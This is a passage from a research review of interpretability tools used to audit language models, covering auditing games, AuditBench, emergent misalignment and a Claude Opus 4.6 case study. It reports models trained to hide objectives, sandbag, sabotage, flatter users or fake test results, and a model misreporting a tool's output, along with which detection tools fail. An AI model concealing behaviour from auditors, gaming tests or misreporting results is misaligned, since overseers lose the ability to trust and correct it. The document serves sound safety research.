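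Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with three-number activations. Prompt A has $h_A = (2, 0, 1)$ and prompt B has $h_B = (0, 0, 0)$. The output is the sum of the second and third numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B. The difference comes entirely from the third number. Now copy A's value along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ into B:

$$h_B' = h_B + v\,v^{\top}(h_A - h_B) = (1, 1, 0)$$

B's output becomes 1, as if the edit had transferred the responsible part, but the third number hasn't changed. The patch took a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, and wrote part of it into the second, which is zero for both prompts. Copying each number separately exposes the mistake, because only copying the third changes B's output from 0 to 1.

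Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a real language model. It seemed to carry information about the position of names in a sentence, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributed almost nothing to the task. They think patching the main activations passed between layers is less prone to this problem than patching inside an MLP.

Edits to dictionary features carry another risk, because replacing an activation with its reconstruction also removes whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this. If $D$ is the decoder matrix and the edit changes the feature strengths from $z$ to $z'$, then

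$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Suppose an activation is (3, 1), the SAE reconstructs it as (3, 0), and a researcher lowers the feature behind the first number from 3 to 1. This formula gives (1, 1). Editing the reconstruction instead gives (1, 0), and any effect of losing the second number would look like an effect of the feature. The formula also leaves the activation unchanged if the features don't change. But the model might never produce the edited activation on its own, and the formula doesn't rule out dormant routes.

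In the rhyme example, adding the "green" feature at the newline shows that activity there can control how the line ends, but that feature wasn't part of the original computation. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence about that computation because the "rabbit" feature was already active. But Lindsey and colleagues generally suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength, which does more than remove them. Setting the feature to zero, or to its strength on a similar poem with another rhyme, would be closer to the model's normal behaviour.

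### Detecting faulty reasoning

Attribution graphs can also be used as input to an error detector, which tests them on a task with right and wrong answers. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used the graphs' structure to distinguish correct from incorrect steps in a model's written reasoning. Errors left recognisable patterns in the graphs, and editing transcoder features corrected some of the faulty reasoning. The detector learns from steps labelled correct or incorrect, and a linear probe could learn from the same examples with far less compute, so it would be the natural baseline. The patterns also differed between kinds of reasoning task, so a detector trained on one kind may miss errors in another.

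## Finding behaviour that a model was trained to hide

Auditing games let researchers check the results of open-ended discovery against a known answer, which they usually don't have. They train a model to have a particular behaviour and to hide it, and investigators who don't know what the behaviour is try to find it. The investigators may question the model, read its activations or search its training data, depending on what the organisers allow.

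### A hidden objective

Much of the later work builds on an auditing game from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. Their model's hidden objective was to please reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The researchers used synthetic documents to help plant this objective, then trained the model not to admit to it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams found the objective.

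The teams had SAEs among several other techniques. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits their success to inspecting which features were active, but a rerun of the game suggests that this was only part of the reason. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), AI agents played the same game. Human teams can play only once because they then know the answer, but agents can start afresh as often as researchers like. Each agent could talk to the model, use interpretability tools and search the training data by meaning. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. When an outer agent pooled the findings of many parallel runs, the success rate rose to 42%.

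Both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning, so a win in this game can't be credited to SAEs alone. Questioning the model helped to check suspicions. In one example run, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed this in conversation. The search had an unusually easy target, since the training data contained documents written to plant the behaviour. Outside auditors can rarely search training data, and usually can only send prompts and read the answers. The success rates may also be somewhat too high, because Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it tested them on.

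Questioning alone is sometimes enough. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models, although a person had to review the transcripts it flagged. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human and an auditing agent examined five models together. They identified all three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour. In a game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), however, investigators who could only question the models failed to identify those that did badly on tests on purpose.

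### Three kinds of secret

Human games are too few to rank tools. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, therefore replaced the human teams with a small language model as auditor. They fine-tuned three families of models:

- Taboo models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never say it.
- User Gender models answer as if they know the user is a woman (or a man), but deny knowing.
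- Side-constraint models follow an extra instruction that appears in the prompt in base64, such as to reply in Polish, and never reveal what it says.

The auditor sees one exchange with the model and the output of one tool. It also knows what kind of secret to look for, so the task is easier than finding an unknown behaviour. The auditor gets one guess, or five for the encoded instruction.

Two of the tools exploit the way chat models process text. Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer, for instance "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. User persona sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that the model learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. Neither tool requires access to activations, but an ordinary chat window doesn't support them.

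The activation-based tools include the logit lens and SAEs. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into next-token scores, much as Arad and colleagues did with feature directions, to list words that the model may be representing without saying them. For SAEs, Cywiński and colleagues had to choose which of the many active features to show the auditor. They ranked each feature $f$ by

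$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is its average strength on the selected tokens and $d_f$ is how often it is active in general. A feature with strength 5 that is active half the time scores about 3.5 (with natural logarithms). One with strength 2 that is active on one token in a thousand scores 13.8, so the rare feature comes first.

When the researchers asked directly for the secret, prefilling and user persona sampling let the auditor succeed more than 90% of the time on the side-constraint and User Gender models. The logit lens and SAEs also helped on these models, but less. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo models, whose training had strongly suppressed the secret word. Prefilling did better on them when the prompt asked for the word in another language.

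Cywiński and colleagues suggest that reading activations was less effective because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, so the secret may not be in its activations at that moment. On ordinary prompts, where the model does use its secret, both kinds of activation-based tool helped in most cases. The same information from the model before fine-tuning was almost no help, which shows that the signal came from the planted secret. Word lists from the logit lens also helped the auditor more than SAE feature labels did. Two of the three secrets are single words or close to it, which suits the logit lens, while feature labels tend to be broad.

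### Fourteen behaviours and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger benchmark, *AuditBench*, in which the investigator gets no hint about the behaviour. It has 56 models, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, with 14 behaviours between them. One model flatters every user, another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third writes code that returns the expected test results without solving the problem.

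The researchers planted each behaviour using either 6,000 chats, half of which showed the behaviour, or 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then trained the models to conceal it, using either ordinary fine-tuning on answers that reveal nothing or a method called KTO, which also penalises answers that reveal the behaviour. Combining these methods gives four versions of each behaviour.

The investigator is an agent based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the target in every configuration, and in all but one it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a judge finds the true behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of target and configuration.

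| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, user persona sampling or prefilling, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, with the helper | 58.0% |
| Summaries of 50 conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
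| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The prompting techniques did not help the agent until another language model wrote it up to 100 varied prompts at a time. The most successful tool has the target model continue a text without any chat format. It did best on models trained on documents, at 82.6% to 86.6%, probably because these models then write text similar to the documents they learned the behaviour from.

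Activation-based tools helped only on the easiest models, which learned the behaviour from documents and were trained to hide it with ordinary fine-tuning. On these models, the success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The difference was less than one percentage point on models that learned the behaviour from chats and were trained to hide it in the same way. On models trained with KTO to hide the behaviour, adding an activation-based tool lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

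The SAE did make a large difference in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it did so in 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government systems led it to ask about AI policy. Prefilling with the helper was more effective still and revealed the scepticism in 15 runs.

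The comparison also gave the SAE less flexibility than the best prompting tools. The agent received SAE features from 50 fixed, general prompts, whereas the helper could write new prompts based on the agent's suspicions. A behaviour that appears only in a narrow context may activate no features on general prompts. The comparison would be fairer if the agent could choose which prompts to run the SAE on. The SAE may also have been at a disadvantage because its dictionary came from the original Llama model, which had none of the behaviours.

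### Evidence that the investigator doesn't use

Many tools in *AuditBench* produced relevant evidence without helping the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. They give three reasons.

The agent never used raw text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could prefill the target's response, it often wrote an opening that the target would probably have chosen anyway, so the target behaved as usual.

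Tools can also mislead an investigator. Steering towards honesty made the models report faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Agents with Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. They missed a model's concern for animal welfare in 27 of 64 runs, while agents with chat alone missed it in only 4.

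An agent may read the right evidence and still not draw the right conclusion. On the model that faked its test results, the SAE showed a feature for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Someone who already knows the behaviour will see the connection, but an investigator who doesn't could equally suspect that the model is bad at puzzles or likes to talk about code. The agent asked general questions about both. This problem isn't specific to SAEs, since agents also mistook one model's growing enthusiasm for flattery, even though Petri's summaries described the enthusiasm explicitly.

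Tests without an investigator can therefore make a tool look better than it is. To develop their tools quickly, Sheshadri and colleagues also had a judge assess individual outputs as evidence, but the judge had a description of the true behaviour. That test measures whether the evidence is present, but an auditor must also think of the right explanation. HypotheSAEs, the method for finding patterns in headlines and reviews, largely avoids this problem because it narrows the search by selecting features that best predict a known target, which an auditor doesn't have.

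People probably have similar difficulties. Anthropic reports that its agents fixated on early hypotheses and that some of their failures resembled those of human auditors. Pooling many independent runs helps because the runs start from different guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may need less help than Haiku 4.5 did.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

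An auditor who has a copy of the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this can be remarkably easy. They ran both versions on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

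Here $h_{i,j}$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$ of text $i$. This is a difference in means like the one used for detection and steering, except that it compares two models on the same texts. It needs no dictionary, labelled examples or knowledge of the fine-tuning data.

The researchers then interpreted $\bar\delta_j$ by converting it into words with the logit lens and a similar method, and by using it to steer the fine-tuned model. One model had been fine-tuned only on sequences of numbers, which were produced in a way that gave it a preference for cats. The words obtained from its difference vector included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered along this vector, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with something about a cosy cat coffee.

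The study measured how useful this is by giving the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and having it describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It covered 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the agent had | Broad purpose found | Most details found |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vectors, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Difference vectors, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No difference vectors, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

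Identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning is an easy standard to meet. For a model fine-tuned to hold false beliefs about baking, it is enough to say that the fine-tuning was about baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues treat this success as a warning about the models, because they think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing cakes all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along $\bar\delta_j$ with the original model's value. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, and predictions of ordinary text got better in two, as one would expect if the trace is overfitting.

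Adding unrelated texts to the fine-tuning data largely removed the trace. One unrelated text for every ten about the false facts already reduced it a lot, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify more than the topic. However, some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary training of a chat model, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace.

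Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem. In an earlier draft, activation-based tools worked unrealistically well on the Taboo models, which had been trained only on the word game. For the final version, they added ten unrelated training examples for each relevant one.

### Models that describe activations in words

With the logit lens or an SAE, an investigator gets a list of words or labels and has to work out what they mean. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model under study. They put a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" in the prompt, with a placeholder token for each activation $v$, and add $v$ to the copy's own activation $h$ at that token:

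$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as $h$. If $h$ has length 10 and $v$ has length 200, the scaling divides $v$ by 20. The oracle can therefore take activations from different layers, or differences between two models, without further adjustment.

Fine-tuning then teaches the copy to answer correctly, using about a million examples. These cover questions about a chatbot's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words before or after the point where the activation came from. Fine-tuning took 90 GPU-hours for Llama-3.3-70B. None of the training activations came from models with planted behaviours.

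The oracles beat the logit lens and SAEs on all three of Cywiński and colleagues' families of models. They found the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. They also matched or beat the best prompting method on every family except the one with the encoded instruction, where prefilling had succeeded more than 90% of the time. In *AuditBench*, where the agent doesn't know what to ask about, oracles were among the two best activation-based tools but did much worse than the best prompting tools.

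An oracle can answer correctly without reading the model's hidden knowledge, by reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering as any reader of that text could. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and then gave the models only a name. The text didn't include the favourite food of "Maria Silva", for example, so the oracle could get it only from what the model had learned. The best oracles for open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, up from 5% without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly.

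Oracles also answer when they have little information, because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt. SAE labels can be wrong too, but a researcher can check them against the texts that activate the feature, while an oracle's answer comes with no such evidence. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) finds problems with both the question-and-answer data and the word-prediction task in the original training. It recommends better conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection than the formula above gives. It still describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles, and predicts that the largest improvements will come from a better training task.

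### The same behaviour planted in different ways

All of these comparisons assume that a planted behaviour resembles one that arises by itself. Planting can go wrong in obvious ways. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their models were inventing replies from the user because of a bug in the training data, and had to retrain the models and repeat the experiments. A less obvious problem is that the method of planting can determine which tools succeed, which Szablewski and colleagues tested directly.

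The researchers planted three harmless behaviours in small open models with about a billion parameters: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each in seven ways. Six fine-tune a finished model on chats, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, with or without unrelated data. The seventh is meant to be more realistic. It repeats a stage of the original training of OLMo, a model whose training data is public, with less than 2.5% of the examples altered to favour the behaviour.

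A behaviour that a model shows more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the training until all seven versions showed it about equally often. For example, the OLMo versions in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of military discussions. The researchers could then attribute the remaining differences in detection to how each version acquired the behaviour.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the difference between each submarine model and its original, and added up the probabilities of words related to the behaviour. At the last layer, the total was 0.69 for the version trained only on chats and 0.03 for the realistic version. One layer earlier, the realistic version had the higher total, at 0.012 compared with 0.003. Someone testing the logit lens on a single version at a single layer could therefore conclude that it works very well or hardly at all.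 Shuffling the training data made little difference in the one family they tested, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gaps.

No method of planting the behaviour was always the easiest to detect, but the realistic version was usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. Szablewski and colleagues also trained another 96 models on answers written by models that already had the behaviour. An investigator using oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these models, compared with 41.1% on the originals. The researchers suggest that the usual training data is written in an unnatural style, which leaves a signature that the new models don't pick up.

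Mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable remedy than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four. The two studies may disagree partly because Minder and colleagues didn't hold the strength of the behaviour constant. In their experiments, unrelated data sometimes weakened the false beliefs as well as the trace.

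### What the SAE found

Szablewski and colleagues also tested an SAE on 12 of the models based on Gemma. They ran each model and its original on 50 general prompts and took the 150 features whose strength had increased the most. A judge who knew the behaviour then counted how many of the features' labels were related to it. To estimate how many labels would match by chance, they had the judge look for submarines in the Italian-food models and for Italian food in the submarine models.

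Only one of the 12 models scored above its noise threshold, with 6.2% of features related to the behaviour against 5.7%. That is a difference of less than one feature out of 150. The highest score among the Italian-food models was 7.0%, below their threshold of 7.5%. The thresholds are rough because each is based on seven control scores.

The SAE did better when the prompts were about a related subject. On military prompts that didn't mention submarines, all five submarine models exceeded the noise level. Only one of the seven Italian-food models did so on food prompts, and only on one of two measures. The comparison with the original model was essential because, without it, even the unmodified Gemma exceeded the noise level. Military text activates some submarine-related features anyway. An SAE may therefore be more useful for following up a suspicion than for forming one, at least in this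 set-up. In the game with the hidden objective, interpretability tools also supplied first suspicions.

The set-up was limited to a very small model and one dictionary of about 16,000 features at a single layer, with automatic labels from Neuronpedia that are sometimes unreliable. SAEs also helped little on general prompts in *AuditBench*, which used a much larger model and a different dictionary.

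Both studies give reasons to expect that behaviour that arises naturally will be harder to find. Comparing a model with its earlier self gave the strongest results, but there may be no suitable earlier version when a behaviour develops gradually over long training. The realistic versions were also often the hardest to interpret, even though Szablewski and colleagues altered only one stage of training. They expect behaviours acquired earlier to be even harder to detect, but haven't tested this. The evidence is also limited to harmless habits in small models, and a more complex behaviour such as deliberate deception might be represented more clearly or more diffusely. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested behaviours that nobody planted, using a much stronger investigator, Claude Opus 4.8. Giving it an SAE, an activation oracle or a related tool that describes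 activations in words did not help it predict the model's behaviour better than reading the transcript alone.

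## Finding the cause of a flawed dataset or an unwanted behaviour

In debugging, researchers already know the symptom and look for its cause, so the search is narrower than in an auditing game, where investigators have to find the misbehaviour itself. Researchers can also compare cases that show the fault with similar cases that don't.

### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

One of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks uses CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A top dictionary feature for this task had an AUC of 0.76 and seemed to respond to ungrammatical text. The researchers read the sentences that activated the feature but were labelled grammatical. Many were ungrammatical, such as "He will can go", so their labels were wrong.

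GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B judged 1,000 random sentences to estimate how many labels were wrong. Their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. This estimate may be too high, because human judges in an earlier check by the dataset's creators disagreed with only 13%.

Logistic regression on raw activations could also find the bad labels. Among sentences labelled grammatical, the five it most confidently classified as ungrammatical are all plainly ungrammatical, including "Susan hopes herself to sleep". The feature's top five are less convincing and include "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is old-fashioned but correct.

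The feature had an advantage in another test. Kantamneni and colleagues trained three classifiers on the original labels: logistic regression, a probe on 128 SAE features, and a classifier using only the grammar feature. They scored all three against the majority vote on new sentences. Overall accuracy was about the same, but on the mislabelled sentences the single feature did best and logistic regression did worst by a considerable margin. This is probably because a probe with thousands of weights can learn the labellers' regular mistakes, whereas the feature's direction was fixed before anyone looked at the labels.

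If the single feature did better on the mislabelled sentences but no better overall, it must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones. The judges were also language models, so they may assess grammar in some of the same ways Gemma does.

### Full stops and question marks

Another task is to distinguish human writing from text by ChatGPT. One feature did this with an AUC of 0.82, although it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Its automatic label, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have misled a researcher. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Their probes read the last token, so they could use this difference directly. Logistic regression's AUC of 0.975 on the task therefore partly reflects how the files were prepared.

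The researchers list other suspicious cases. A feature for strings of numbers identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782. Another feature scored about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, apparently because it tracked the length of the text.

Smith and colleagues found a similar flaw in an early version of their data on harmful requests. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks, because the harmless prompts included questions while the harmful ones were all instructions. A probe could have scored well on this data by detecting questions, then misclassified harmful questions as harmless. The team removed such differences before the main comparison, which also helped the linear probe.

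Finding the flaw does not require a dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their logistic regression for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looked at where it scored highest. Most of the top tokens were punctuation, which reveals the flaw. Smith and colleagues think this approach could also have exposed their own problem, given more time, but they doubt they would have noticed it if they had used only linear probes and never read the data.

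In both studies, the researchers used the SAE first and tried the alternative afterwards, when they already knew what to look for. A probe is also limited because it combines everything it has learned into one score. If it relies on both punctuation and text length, its top tokens may reveal only the stronger of the two, whereas a dictionary lists them separately.

Smith and colleagues point out that the flaw is in the texts, so the dictionary can come from a different model than the one that will use the data. A researcher could check a dataset with a small open model and its published SAEs before training a larger model on it.

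### Bad advice that spreads

Faults in a model are harder to trace. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The malicious answers are easy to notice, but their cause is hard to guess because writing insecure code and wishing people harm seem quite different.

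Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. The researchers looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer:

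1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, and measured how much each feature's average strength had changed.
2. They kept the 1,000 features that had increased the most.
3. They steered the models with each of these, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding them made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.
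5. They read the texts that most activated these ten features.

The strongest feature, named the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Several of the other features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did produce factual errors.

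Wang and colleagues infer that a model learns many kinds of character from its original training texts. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because strengthening them makes the training answers more probable. The model then shows those characters' other behaviour too. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) describes parallel work that also found features that are more active in misaligned versions of Llama and Qwen.

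Reading a model's written reasoning is much simpler than using an SAE, and it pointed to the same explanation. The OpenAI team had also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. In its reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona" or mentioned other characters, so someone could have arrived at the persona hypothesis from these texts alone. Wang and colleagues say that SAEs led them to the explanation faster than simpler methods for finding directions, but they are describing their experience of the project and did not measure the difference.

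They also describe their case as fairly easy, since they knew the misbehaviour, had prompts that produced it and a model that could grade it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. To see how much knowing the misbehaviour mattered, they repeated the first step on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. They could therefore find candidate features without knowing the misbehaviour, but they still had to know it to test which features caused it.

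### The same fault without a dictionary

Soligo and colleagues studied the same fault with a difference in means in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took a misaligned model's average activation on its misaligned answers and subtracted the average on its aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, adding the resulting direction made a normal model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models behave better. The method needs graded answers but no dictionary. It shows that models with different fine-tuning share a cause, but the direction is a list of numbers, so a researcher still has to find out what it represents.

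Other methods start from a guess about the cause. Persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) start from the name of a trait, such as "evil", and compare a model's activations when it does and doesn't show that trait. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a related contrast on a model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf gave the original model the same reply twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the reply was the same, the difference in activations had to come from how the model represented the speaker.

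Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects and found that they largely shared a small set of directions. Adding these directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Removing them from the activations during fine-tuning on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the edit also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the drop to zero is less impressive because the model had nothing to generalise from.

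The most effective repair using a single SAE feature restored one that training had weakened. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that became weaker after training on bad advice. The one that weakened the most was active at the start of every chatbot response and on plain, explanatory web pages. Adding it back reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with incoherent answers also below 1%. Every other feature that repaired the models made them less coherent.

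| Method | Needed in advance | What it found | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, comparing two models | Both models, an SAE, test prompts, a grader | Features with readable descriptions, such as the toxic persona | Below 1% misaligned after restoring one feature |
| Difference in means on answers | The misaligned model and graded answers | One direction that works across several models | From 17% to 0.25% misaligned, as Nadaf cites the result |
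| Contrast between two speakers | The original model and the idea that persona matters | A few directions shared by four subjects | From 27.7% to zero, but only as prevention during training |
| More fine-tuning | Correct examples | No cause | 0.1% to 0.5% misaligned after 35 training steps |

The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and test questions differ. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. Even within the difference-in-means study, the result depended on the layer. According to Nadaf, removing the direction at a single layer left 4% of the answers misaligned.

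The last row is awkward for interpretability, because it shows that fine-tuning can mostly correct a model's behaviour without anyone knowing why it misbehaved. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code, in 35 steps of four examples each, after which one ambiguous answer remained. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although it had nothing to do with the original fault. On a wider set of prompts, some kinds of misbehaviour hadn't fully returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

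Knowing the cause may be more useful for catching the problem early. Wang and colleagues trained models on different mixes of correct and incorrect examples. Misaligned answers first appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others. The obvious baseline for such a warning is a difference-in-means direction from the same misaligned models, which would take much less compute to obtain than a dictionary of 2.1 million features.

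### Tracing a fault in a single model

The features that change the most during fine-tuning aren't necessarily the ones that cause the fault, and there may be no suitable earlier model to compare with. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) therefore used only the faulty model. They collected prompts that sometimes led to a bad answer and sometimes to an acceptable one, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the bad answer.

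Let $L$ be the loss on an answer, which is low when the model finds the answer probable. Let $a$ be the activation at a token of the prompt, $\bar a$ the average activation over many prompts, and $d$ the feature's direction. If $g$ is the gradient of $L$ with respect to $a$, then replacing the activation's extent along $d$ with its average value would raise the loss by approximately

$$\delta = -(g \cdot d)\,\big((a - \bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

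Suppose $g \cdot d$ is −0.2 and the activation along the direction is 3, compared with an average of 1. Then $\delta$ is 0.4, so the answer would be less probable without this feature. Another feature might have a steeper gradient of −0.5 but be at its average value, so its $\delta$ is zero. This feature could have produced the answer but didn't. $\delta$ was averaged over the prompt's tokens, and the result for the acceptable answer was subtracted.

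Using 35 pairs of answers, they tried this on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on false health information. The 100 highest-scoring features included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than did the 100 features that differed most between this model and an aligned one. The same was true for a second fault, in which a model agreed with users' beliefs when it shouldn't have.

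Unexpectedly, the same feature ranked first in both cases. It was active on heated political argument, and steering with it made answers aggressive and extreme. This raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than steering with any other candidate. The feature may still not fully explain either behaviour, since a general push towards extreme language could worsen many kinds of behaviour. Pairs of good and bad answers could also be used to compute a difference-in-means direction, which would be the natural comparison for this method too.

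*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses the two-model comparison to find the training data responsible for an unwanted behaviour. The researchers take the 200 features that increased most for each subject and choose among them by label, favouring labels about jailbreaks, toxic content, manipulation or mockery. This saves work if the persona explanation is right, but the search would miss a cause with an innocent-sounding label.

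### Two faults in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used several of these tools together before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes two faults that nobody had planted. An automated audit, which tests a model through conversations, found the first. When a tool returned a surprising result, the model sometimes reported the result it had expected instead. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose answer is 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

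In the transcript, the model wrote 491 in its report in place of the tool's 492. SAE features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected that the model was deliberately lying. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had calculated an answer while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, a feature for numbers ending in 91 from that calculation outcompeted one for numbers ending in 92 from the tool. The deception features were active after the model had written 491. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't planned to deceive anyone, but did represent its statement as misleading once it had made it.

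The SAE features alone would have supported the wrong diagnosis. They correctly indicated that deception was represented somewhere in the transcript, but finding the cause also required knowing when it appeared and what had produced the number.

The second fault was that early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in another language. One user wrote in English that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka at night, and the model replied in Russian. The word "vodka" does not seem to have been the trigger. A feature for Russia was already active on the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

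Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the search continued. Their tool consists of two copies of the language model. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2$$

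where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt activation. This is the same reconstruction goal as an SAE's, but with a short text in the middle instead of a list of features. The *System Card* describes what appears to be the same tool as a kind of activation oracle.

In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to write it. The model seemed to be looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they then found such examples in the fine-tuning data.

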